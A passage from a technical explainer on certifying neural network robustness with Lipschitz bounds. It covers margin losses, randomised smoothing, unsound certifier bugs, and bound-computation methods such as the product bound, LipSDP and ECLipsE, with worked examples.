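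Tsuzuku and colleagues remove this shortcut by adding √2·r·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where r is the radius they want to certify. The correct class then has the highest score only if the certified radius exceeds r. With L = 2 and r = 0.5, the addition is 1.41, so the loss treats an input with a margin of 1.2 as misclassified even though the network classifies it correctly. Scaling up the scores doesn't help, because L and the addition grow with them. If r is too large, the loss is lowest for a network that gives every input the same scores.

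They tested the method on a small classifier of 28 × 28 images. The median certified radius was 0.012 after ordinary training, enough to cover a change of one brightness step out of 255 in nine pixels, and 1.02 with the new loss. An attack on the ordinary network typically succeeded with changes of length 0.97, about 80 times its certified radius. For the network trained with the new loss, the smallest successful changes were typically 1.72 times the certified radius, so most of the improvement came from tighter certificates.

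The improvement was smaller for a 16-layer residual network that read house numbers from photographs. Accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 rose from 21.0% to 55.1%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. The median certified radius was only about 0.03.

Brau and colleagues describe several related losses. The hinge loss max(0, √2·L·ε − M) is zero once an input is correctly classified with a certified radius of at least ε, so training no longer adjusts the network for that input. Globally robust networks, a design by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, have an extra output for "not certified". Its score is the second-highest class score plus √2·L·ε, so it is the highest output whenever the certified radius is below ε.

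### How the choice of constant affects trained networks

Researchers compare networks by their certified robust accuracy at a fixed radius ε. This is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The network's true robust accuracy is at least this share and at most its accuracy under attack, since an attack may miss an adversarial example.

Chiron and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 under different limits L, three times per limit. The table gives average results for certified radii of at least 36/255, or about 0.141, and for attacks of length up to 0.5.

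| L | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy at 0.141 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

An ordinary network without a limit reached 93.0% on unaltered images and 0.3% under attack.

The network trained with L = 4 had a certified robust accuracy of 62.1%, higher than the network trained with L = 1, the tightest limit. Dividing the L = 4 network's scores by 4 would make it 1-Lipschitz without changing its certified accuracy. The limit matters during training because the cross-entropy loss depends on the scale of the scores. When L is small, all margins are small, and the loss falls almost linearly as the margin grows. Widening the margin of an easy image then reduces the loss nearly as much as correcting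 a mistake. When L is 128, a certified radius of 0.141 requires a margin of 25.6, but the loss is close to zero long before the margin gets that large, so training no longer increases it.

A certificate can greatly underestimate a network's robustness. The L = 128 network had almost no certified images at a radius of 0.141, but it still classified about a third correctly under attacks more than three times as large.

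Chiron and colleagues' own method adjusts L during training until the network's confidence needs no temperature correction. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, and certified robust accuracy was 34.5%. Subtracting 3 from the correct class's score in the loss, which demands larger margins, raised certified robust accuracy to 63.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.6% to 76.9%. Networks whose confidence matches their accuracy can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

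*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares two fully connected networks that both classified about 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. In attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound stayed more accurate as the changes to the images grew. It was less confident at first, but its confidence fell more slowly.

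These bounds use the root-mean-square norm, which divides Euclidean length by the square root of the number of entries. For 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, they correspond to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. The experiment measured resistance to particular attacks, so its results don't certify either network's robustness. The two networks also used different algorithms to update their weights, so the smaller Lipschitz bound may not explain the whole difference in resistance.

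### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, a certified radius of 0.5 means that it will also classify every image within that distance as a dog. Certified robust accuracy therefore includes only correctly classified inputs.

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, so the prediction may or may not change beyond it. The radius can be far below that distance when L is a loose bound, and it holds only for the norm used. In the Euclidean norm, turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1, which a radius of 0.24 doesn't cover but Tsuzuku and colleagues' median radius of 1.02 does.

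### Errors in certification software

The formula for the certified radius assumes exact arithmetic, but software rounds when it computes L and the scores, and it may contain bugs. A certifier is sound if it never certifies a radius within which the prediction can change, so it must not underestimate L.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that the original software for globally robust networks was unsound. They took an ordinary network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This hardly affects the network's true Lipschitz constant, but the software's estimate became far too small. The software reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682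 of the images it had certified, out of 10,000 in the test set.

The cause was a safeguard against division by zero. To estimate a spectral norm, the software repeatedly divided a vector by its length, adding 10⁻⁹ to the length each time. This makes no practical difference for ordinary weights, but it shrinks the estimate when the weights are very small.

A second bug caused the software to certify inputs at every radius when all class scores were equal, even though such inputs have a margin of zero. When searching for the runner-up class, the software excluded every class with the same score as the top class, so no classes remained.

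In a third failure, rounding made the computed Lipschitz bound exactly 0 when the weights were extremely small, so the software certified everything. Even without bugs or rounding, the software's method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates it.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. For soundness, it uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers and approaches the spectral norm from above. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old software. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds.

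The replacement handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Its proof also assumes that the network itself uses exact arithmetic. Real networks round at every step, so a complete guarantee would have to bound that rounding error too.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a Lipschitz function out of any classifier, even one with jumps. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the result cannot change within the Euclidean radius

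R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal probability Φ. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 1.16.

This is also a Lipschitz guarantee. The transformed score Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves this for σ = 1, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) states it for every σ.

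To see where the constant comes from, suppose the original classifier returns class A on one side of a flat boundary, and x lies on that side at a distance a from the boundary. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the class, so the probability of A is Φ(a/σ). Moving x towards the boundary by a distance t changes the probability to Φ((a − t)/σ), so the transformed score falls by exactly t/σ, from a/σ to (a − t)/σ. A flat boundary is the worst case, because no classifier with the same probability of A at x can lose more of that probability over the same distance.

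The gap between the transformed scores of two classes can shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap by this rate gives the formula for R. The factor is 2 instead of √2 because the limit applies to each score separately, not to the length of the whole score vector.

Without the transformation Φ⁻¹, the certificate would be weaker. The probability itself has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.399/σ, the steepest slope of Φ(z/σ). With σ = 0.5, this bound guarantees only that a fall from 0.99 to 0.5 takes a distance of at least 0.61, about half the radius that the transformed score gives. The bound is loose because the probability changes much more slowly near 1 than its Lipschitz constant, and Φ⁻¹ corrects for this.

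The method usually can't calculate p_A and p_B exactly, so it estimates them from samples, and its certificates hold only with high probability. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, note that a useful guarantee for a single image often takes hundreds of runs of the network. A network with a known Lipschitz bound needs only one run, and its guarantee is deterministic.

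They also cite findings that the largest certifiable radius shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The Euclidean formula doesn't include the number of inputs, but converting its radius to the maximum norm requires dividing by the square root of that number. For a 28 × 28 image, a Euclidean radius of 0.64 guarantees safety if no pixel changes by more than about 0.023.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses the same property, with the constant 1/σ, to certify feature encoders, which are networks that output features for other systems to use rather than class labels.

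### Why a small slope at the input is not enough

A certificate requires a bound on the slope throughout a neighbourhood, because the slope at the input can be almost zero even when a much steeper region lies nearby. Take a single neuron with activation function sigmoid(100z), where the predicted class changes when the output falls below 0.5. At z = 0.2 the output is almost exactly 1 and the slope is about 0.0000002. Lowering z by just over 0.2 changes the class, but an estimate that assumed the slope stayed constant would put the required change at more than two million. The global Lipschitz constant of 25 gives a certified distance of 0.5/25 = 0.02, which is conservative but correct.

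Saturation once looked like a defence against adversarial attacks because small input changes have little effect on a neuron operating in the flat part of its activation function. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) proposed training networks to keep their neurons in these flat parts. This also leaves almost no gradient (the slope of the network's error with respect to each input) for gradient-based attacks to follow.

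*Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) found that the apparent robustness came from unreliable gradient estimates. An attack with more stable estimates still found adversarial examples. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) adds that the protection depends critically on the size of a neuron's weights. With large weights, a small input change can move the pre-activation out of the flat region and across the steep region.

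Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed a discontinuous activation function instead. It keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the vector (1.00, 0.99) becomes (1.00, 0), while (0.99, 1.00) becomes (0, 1.00). The outputs are 100 times as far apart as the inputs. Like the step function, it jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant.

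Xiao and colleagues intended the jumps to make gradients useless to an attacker, and in their tests the networks withstood attacks better than ordinary ones did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that earlier work had called this kind of gradient masking a fundamental flaw. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that a later evaluation found the defence vulnerable. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) says that defences that rely on hidden gradients "target weaknesses in some attacks, rather than eliminating adversarial examples".

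## Why the product bound overestimates, and how tighter bounds are computed

The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because its slope is −1 on one side of zero and 1 on the other. A network can compute it with two ReLU neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The hidden layer has weights 1 and −1, and the output layer has weights 1 and 1. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is √2·√2 = 2, twice the true constant.

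The two hidden neurons are never active together, so the hidden layer never stretches a difference by √2, which would require both to pass it on. When x is positive, only the first neuron is active, and raising x by 0.1 changes the hidden outputs by (0.1, 0) and the final output by 0.1. When x is negative, only the second is active, and the same increase changes the hidden outputs by (0, −0.1) and the final output by −0.1.

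The gap can be far wider in larger networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which the product bound was too large by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰. Since a certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz bound, a bound 100 times too large makes every radius 100 times too small.

### Inactive neurons, biases and rescaling

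Some neurons are inactive for every input. Kuang and colleagues give the example of two ReLU neurons in a row:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y)

Since y is never negative, the second neuron's pre-activation is never positive, and z is always 0. The product bound is 1,000,000, but the true Lipschitz constant is 0. In a second construction, a neuron's slope is −1,000,000 when an earlier output lies between two limits, and 0 otherwise. That factor counts towards the network's constant only if some input brings the earlier output between the limits, and we can't tell from the weights' norms whether any input does.

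Biases can have a similar effect. Suppose 100 ReLU neurons all receive the same number x with weight 1, and their output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight matrices have norm 10, so the product bound is 100. If every bias is 1, the neurons' contributions cancel in pairs and the network always returns 0. If the neurons with output weight −1 keep the bias 1 and the others have the bias −1, the network has slope −50 between x = −1 and x = 1. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 0 or 50 depending on the biases, but the product bound is 100 in both cases because it does not depend on them.

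The product bound also depends on the relative scale of the weights in different layers. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 cancels this. Rescaling the first neuron this way in the network for |x| gives hidden weights 10 and −1 and output weights 0.1 and 1. The network still computes |x|, but its product bound rises from 2 to 10.1. Larger factors can make the product bound of almost any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

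The same freedom can lower the bound. For a network with weight matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃, Kuang and colleagues search for diagonal matrices Λ₁ and Λ₂ with positive entries that minimise

‖W₃Λ₂‖ · ‖Λ₂⁻¹W₂Λ₁‖ · ‖Λ₁⁻¹W₁‖

This rescaled product bound is valid for any activation function with slopes between −1 and 1, not only for ReLU. The Jacobian contains each layer's slopes as a diagonal matrix D, and diagonal matrices commute, so Λ⁻¹DΛ = D and inserting the factors leaves the Jacobian unchanged. But rescaling cannot bring the bound for |x| below 2, because it does not use the fact that the two neurons are never active together.

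### Layers that stretch different directions

The product bound is also too large when consecutive layers stretch different directions most. Let W₁ have rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and let W₂ be the row (0, 3). The hidden layer triples the first input, but the output layer gives it zero weight. With ReLU, the network computes 3·ReLU(x₂), whose Lipschitz constant is 3, while the product bound is 3 · 3 = 9.

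Scaman and Virmaux estimated how large this effect can be for wide layers that each stretch one randomly chosen direction far more than any other. Each activation layer can then only partly align the main output direction of one weight matrix with the main input direction of the next, which reduces the bound by a factor of about π. With five weight matrices and four activation layers between them, the bound falls by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. They describe this as the best improvement one can hope for, since the layers of a trained network are not independent and usually stretch several directions strongly.

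SeqLip searches for the worst slopes separately between each pair of neighbouring weight matrices. It can try every combination of slopes only if the layers have at most about 20 neurons. For wider layers it uses a step-by-step search that may miss the worst combination, so the result is no longer a guaranteed bound.

Pintore and Després give a bound for the maximum norm that takes little computation and never exceeds the product bound. They replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices together, and take the norm of the result. For the example above, this gives 3, the exact constant, instead of 9.

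### Using the sign of the slope

Wherever a network with one hidden layer is differentiable, its Jacobian is W₂DW₁, and the diagonal matrix D contains the activation slopes. ReLU's slopes lie between 0 and 1, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest norm of W₂DW₁ over all diagonal D with entries in that range. For |x|, written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), this bound is the largest value of |d₁ − d₂|, which is 1. The product bound is 2 because it uses only the fact that no slope is larger than 1 in size, which also allows d₁ = 1 and d₂ = −1.

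Pintore and Després show that the maximum always occurs when every slope is 0 or 1. But a network with 200 hidden neurons has 2²⁰⁰ patterns of 0s and 1s, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, so trying them all is impossible.

A simpler bound, which they credit to Patrick Combettes and Jean-Christophe Pesquet, splits D into ½(I + Z), where the entries of Z lie between −1 and 1. The triangle inequality then gives

‖W₂DW₁‖ ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖

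For |x|, the product W₂W₁ is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so the bound is 0 + ½·2 = 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. The number of terms in the expanded product doubles with each hidden layer, from two for one layer to 2²⁰, about a million, for twenty.

*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) uses a similar split, called loop transformation, as a middle option between the product bound and the more computationally intensive LipSDP. Loop transformation writes each activation function as a straight line plus a remainder. For ReLU, these are z/2 and |z|/2, and the remainder has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2.

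### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, the gradient at an input is the sum of the active neurons' input weight vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight. If every pattern of active and inactive neurons occurs for some input, the network's Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest sum that any subset of these scaled vectors can produce. Adding a vector can lengthen one sum and shorten another, so we cannot find the longest sum by considering each neuron separately.

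Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. They showed how to translate another NP-hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube, into a question about the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. This is a worst-case result, so exact computation can still be feasible for particular networks.

### LipSDP: from slopes to a solvable problem

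Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the search over patterns. Their method, LipSDP, turns the slope range into a quadratic inequality. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δzᵢ be the resulting difference in neuron i's pre-activation, and Δσᵢ the difference in its output. If the activation function's slope range runs from α to β, then Δσᵢ lies between αΔzᵢ and βΔzᵢ, so

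(Δσᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(Δσᵢ − βΔzᵢ) ≤ 0

For a slope range from 0 to 1, this becomes

Δσᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δσᵢ) ≥ 0

The output difference therefore has the same sign as the pre-activation difference, or is zero, and is no larger.

The aim is to find the smallest ρ for which we can prove ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², where Δf is the difference in the network's output. To use the inequalities, LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and requires

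‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + Σᵢ 2λᵢΔσᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δσᵢ) ≤ 0

for all possible values of Δx and the Δσᵢ, including combinations that the network never produces. In the actual network, every term of the sum is at least zero. The first two terms together must then be at most zero, which makes √ρ a Lipschitz bound.

In a network with one hidden layer, Δz = W₁Δx and Δf = W₂Δσ. The left side is then a quadratic function of Δx and Δσ, with the matrix

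M = [ −ρI, W₁ᵀT ; TW₁, W₂ᵀW₂ − 2T ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks and T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The requirement holds exactly when M has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under this condition is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem in which the unknowns enter a matrix linearly and the matrix must have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. Such problems are convex, so standard software can find the global minimum.

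Deeper networks need one larger matrix that covers all the layers. For 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this matrix has 984 rows, and the unknowns are ρ and 200 multipliers. Luo and colleagues classify LipSDP as a convex relaxation, which replaces the true set of possibilities with a larger set that is easier to search. The result is therefore a valid bound, but not always the exact constant.

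### Solving LipSDP by hand for |x|

Let u be the difference in x, and let a and b be the differences in the outputs of the two neurons. Their pre-activations differ by u and −u, and the network's output differs by a + b. With the same multiplier λ for both neurons, the left side of the requirement is

(a + b)² − ρu² + 2λa(u − a) + 2λb(−u − b)

For λ = 1, the terms without u add up to (a + b)² − 2a² − 2b² = −(a − b)², which leaves

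−ρu² + 2u(a − b) − (a − b)²

With ρ = 1, this equals −(u − (a − b))², which is never positive. LipSDP therefore gives the bound √1 = 1. No smaller ρ is possible, because 1 is the true constant.

The bound depends on the multiplier λ. If λ is below 1, no ρ works, because for u = 0 and a = b = 1 the expression equals 4 − 4λ, which is positive. If λ is above 1, the smallest possible ρ is λ, so the bound is √λ. With λ = 4, the bound is 2, no better than the product bound.

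### What the slope range leaves out

LipSDP uses only the weights and the slope range, so its bound must hold for every activation function with slopes in that range. For a range from 0 to 1, this includes the identity function σ(z) = z. With this activation, the network's Lipschitz constant is the norm of the product of its weight matrices, so LipSDP's bound is always at least that large.

LipSDP gives a loose bound for the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The bound is 2 because the product of the network's weight matrices is 2, but the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is also the same for every choice of biases, because biases cancel in Δz, the difference between the pre-activations for two inputs. For the network of 100 neurons with alternating output weights, LipSDP gives 50 even when the biases make the output constant.

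| Network | Product bound | Best rescaled product | LipSDP | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1·ReLU(10x) + ReLU(−x) | 10.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 100 alternating neurons, all biases 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on networks with five hidden layers that classified more than 97% of MNIST test images correctly. Its bounds were tighter than those from SeqLip and from Combettes and Pesquet's method, and close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices. Fazlyab and colleagues treat this norm as a lower limit on the true constant, but the third row of the table shows that this is wrong for ReLU networks. LipSDP's bounds were therefore nearly as tight as the slope range allows, but the true constants could have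 been lower.

### Why the multipliers must be diagonal

The original paper also proposed a more accurate version of LipSDP, with an extra multiplier for every pair of neurons. Its justification was that all the neurons use the same activation function, so the slope inequality should also hold when Δz₁ − Δz₂ and Δσ₁ − Δσ₂ replace the differences for a single neuron.

This inequality fails, for example, when one ReLU neuron's pre-activation rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −2 to −1. Both pre-activations rise by 1, so Δz₁ − Δz₂ = 0. The outputs rise by 1 and 0, so Δσ₁ − Δσ₂ = 1. The inequality would then require 1·(0 − 1) = −1 to be at least zero.

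Bounds from that version can therefore be too small. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) uses a diagonal matrix T, which avoids the published counterexamples. The derivation above and the values in the table also use only diagonal multipliers.

### An early comparison of ReLU and leaky ReLU

In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues also used LipSDP to compare activation functions. They trained ReLU and leaky ReLU networks with three hidden layers on MNIST to 97% test accuracy. The leaky ReLU networks had larger Lipschitz bounds, although both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

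Leaky ReLU's slope range, from α to 1, lies inside ReLU's range from 0 to 1, so with the same weights, LipSDP's bound for leaky ReLU could not have been larger than its bound for ReLU. The difference must have come from the weights the networks learned, and it may not carry over to other data or training methods.

### Computing the bound layer by layer

LipSDP becomes slow as networks grow. On a nine-core computer, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one with 3,000. Using a single multiplier for each layer cut the longer time to 8 minutes, but this version is sensitive to how the weights are scaled. For the network 0.1·ReLU(10x) + ReLU(−x), whose Lipschitz constant is 1, it gives a bound of 5.05.

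They also split deep networks into blocks of five layers, bounded each block separately and multiplied the results. Bounding a network with 500 layers of 100 neurons each took about 12 minutes this way. However, multiplying the blocks' bounds still assumes that the worst cases of neighbouring blocks coincide, as the product bound does for layers.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, break the large problem into one small problem per layer without cutting the network into blocks. The product bound carries only one number from layer to layer, the largest stretching factor so far. ECLipsE carries a matrix, which also records how far differences can grow in each direction. It starts with M₀ = I and computes

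Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ

where Λᵢ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. Each equals 2/ρ times the corresponding multiplier in the notation used above for LipSDP, because ECLipsE divides the whole inequality by ρ. For any two inputs, let Δᵢ be the difference between the outputs of layer i. The matrices ensure that

ΔᵢᵀMᵢΔᵢ ≤ Δᵢ₋₁ᵀMᵢ₋₁Δᵢ₋₁

so this weighted squared length never grows from one layer to the next. If the network has K weight matrices, the final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_K M_(K−1)⁻¹ W_Kᵀ.

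With multipliers matched in this way, the calculation proves exactly the same bound as the large matrix. ECLipsE can still give a looser result than LipSDP because it fixes the multipliers one layer at a time. For each layer, it solves a small semidefinite program that takes the next weight matrix into account. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses the formula

λᵢ = 2 / (largest eigenvalue of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ)

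for all the neurons in a layer and needs no semidefinite program.

For |x|, the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and largest eigenvalue 2, so ECLipsE-Fast sets λ₁ = 1. The final bound is √(2/λ₁) = √2, or about 1.41. In the full version, λ₁ can approach 2, which lowers the bound to the exact constant, 1. The faster version gives a looser bound because its formula for λ₁ does not use the output weights.

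Xu and Sivaranjani report that their algorithms were up to several thousand times faster than earlier methods on deeper networks and gave similar or sometimes tighter bounds.

Kuang and colleagues compared ECLipsE with the rescaled product bound on a ReLU network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs, trained on MNIST to at least 97% accuracy. The product bound was 26.78. Rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and ECLipsE gave 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. With the same margins, rescaling would increase the certified radii by 22% over those from the product bound, and ECLipsE would increase them by 50%.

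### Local bounds from narrower slope ranges

Restricting the inputs to a small ball can narrow each neuron's slope range, as in Hein and Andriushchenko's local bounds. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses these narrower ranges in the layer-by-layer method and proves that narrowing a slope range never loosens the LipSDP bound.

For a ball of radius r around an input, the method first computes every neuron's pre-activation at the centre. It then uses the previous layer's matrix to find a Lipschitz bound ℓ for each pre-activation with respect to the network's input. If the pre-activation is c at the centre, it stays between c − rℓ and c + rℓ throughout the ball. The activation function's slopes on this interval form the neuron's new slope range, which the method uses to compute the next layer's matrix.

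A ReLU neuron has slope 0 if its interval contains only negative numbers and slope 1 if it contains only positive numbers. If every neuron in a layer fits one of these cases, the layer is linear within the ball, and the method can merge it with the next layer.

This local bound depends on the biases, unlike a global LipSDP bound, because the biases affect the pre-activations at the centre. It can also account for inactive neurons. In the network ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), if x stays between 0.5 and 1.5, the second neuron's pre-activation is at most −500,000, so its slope and the local bound are both 0.

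A local bound can be many orders of magnitude smaller than the product bound. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a randomly generated leaky ReLU network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, whose product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. They reduced the radius of the ball in steps from 5 to 1/3,125. The bound from the most accurate version of the method fell sharply at a radius of 1/25 and approached 0.0015, the norm of the network's slope at the centre, for small enough balls. The local constant cannot be smaller than that norm, so the bound was nearly exact for those balls.

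They also compared 13 algorithms on small random ReLU networks, with a limit of 10 minutes per network. At 40 neurons per layer, SeqLip did not finish even with five layers, and Combettes and Pesquet's method did not finish with 20. LipSDP with one multiplier per neuron and the most accurate local version gave some of the tightest bounds.

On one larger network, with 40 layers of 100 ELU neurons, the local bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than the LipSDP bound. This is in part because the LipSDP bound covered all inputs instead of a ball of radius 1, and because LipSDP had to multiply the bounds of ten-layer blocks to finish in time.

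The gain was smaller on an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, trained with a penalty on large slopes. Its product bound was 236. For 20 sampled inputs, the average certified radius from the local bounds was 6.14 times the average from the product bound.

The theorem that guarantees a solution at every layer assumes that no neuron's slope range contains both negative and positive numbers. ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and ELU always meet this condition. GELU and SiLU may violate it because their slopes can be negative.

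### Exact methods

Exact methods consider only the patterns of active neurons that can occur. Jordan and Dimakis use a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron has an unknown that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Linear constraints link this unknown to the sign of the neuron's pre-activation, and the program searches for the largest slope. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it rules out the pattern with both neurons active, because x and −x cannot both be positive. It therefore finds the exact constant, 1, while LipSDP gives 2.

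Bhowmick and colleagues use branch and bound, which computes an upper bound on the slope over the whole input region, splits the region along the boundary where a neuron switches between active and inactive, and bounds each part again. A part needs no further splitting if its upper bound is no higher than a slope already found.

For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, the first upper bound is 2, because either neuron could be active. Splitting the interval at zero leaves exactly one active neuron in each half, so the slope is 1 in both halves.

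Both approaches can take exponential time, since each neuron that can switch may double the number of cases. Kuang and colleagues mention a method by Felix Biertümpfel, Bin Hu and Peter Seiler (2026) that adds an exponential-time search to a semidefinite program to tighten its bound. They also note that for small enough regions, polynomial-time methods can compute the local constant as accurately as desired, so the hardest cases are global constants and local constants over large regions.

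### Activation functions that sort

Some networks use activation functions that sort their inputs instead of acting on each one separately. MaxMin, for example, takes two pre-activations and returns the larger followed by the smaller. Each output depends on both inputs, so LipSDP's inequality for a single neuron does not apply.

Similar inequalities hold for the pair as a whole. Let p be the larger number and q the smaller. Then p + q = a + b and p − q = |a − b|. For two different inputs, the differences therefore satisfy

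Δp + Δq = Δa + Δb

(Δp − Δq)² ≤ (Δa − Δb)²

After squaring the equation, we can give both relations multipliers and add them to the semidefinite program. The multiplier for the equation can be negative because both sides are always equal.

The product bound does not use the information in the equation. For example, if a = x and b = −x, a network that returns p + q always outputs 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. The product bound is √2·√2 = 2, while the equation gives Δp + Δq = 0 and therefore the exact constant.

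### The product bound during training

The discussion so far has assumed fixed weights, but training can change them, and many different sets of weights compute nearly the same function. Kuang and colleagues argue that training a network to keep its product bound small will produce weights for which the bound is much tighter.

They prove this only for a simple case, a network of square matrices without activation functions that must return its input unchanged, so its true constant is 1. With W₁ = diag(10, 1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 1), for example, the network returns its input but has a product bound of 10·1 = 10. The smallest product bound for any weights that compute this function is exactly 1, and weights that reach it have matrices that each scale all directions equally.

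For such networks, the evidence comes from experiments. Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers under ten Lipschitz limits between 10 and 100. In one group, they trained ReLU networks with a penalty on the product bound, adjusting the penalty during training to keep the bound near the limit. They compared these networks with several designs, including Sandwich, whose weights satisfy the LipSDP condition by construction.

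At the tightest limit, 10, the ReLU networks' training loss was 7.5 times that of Sandwich, but at limits of about 60 and above it was slightly lower than Sandwich's. The product bound therefore substantially worsened results only under tight limits. Kuang and colleagues obtained better results at every limit by replacing ReLU with a combination of sine and cosine.

The methods differed little in practice, with test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit, though all the networks had only 100 neurons per hidden layer. The product bound is fast enough to compute at every training step, whereas ECLipsE took almost five minutes to bound a single network of similar size.

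## Choosing activations for networks trained under a Lipschitz limit

If every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and its certified radii follow from its margins alone. But the network must still keep the classes far enough apart to distinguish them. ReLU shrinks many differences between inputs, and later layers with norm 1 cannot enlarge them again. Many designs for 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use activation functions that sort or fold their inputs.

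### Keeping the weights at norm 1

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by its spectral norm. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), for example, has singular values of about 6.71 and 2.24, which become 1 and 1/3 after the division. The normalised matrix doesn't stretch any differences between inputs, but it shrinks differences in one direction to a third of their length. Ten such layers could shrink a difference by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

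A square orthogonal matrix preserves every length because all its singular values are 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, obtain such matrices with a method by Björck and Bowie, which in its simplest form repeatedly replaces a matrix A with

A(I + ½(I − AᵀA))

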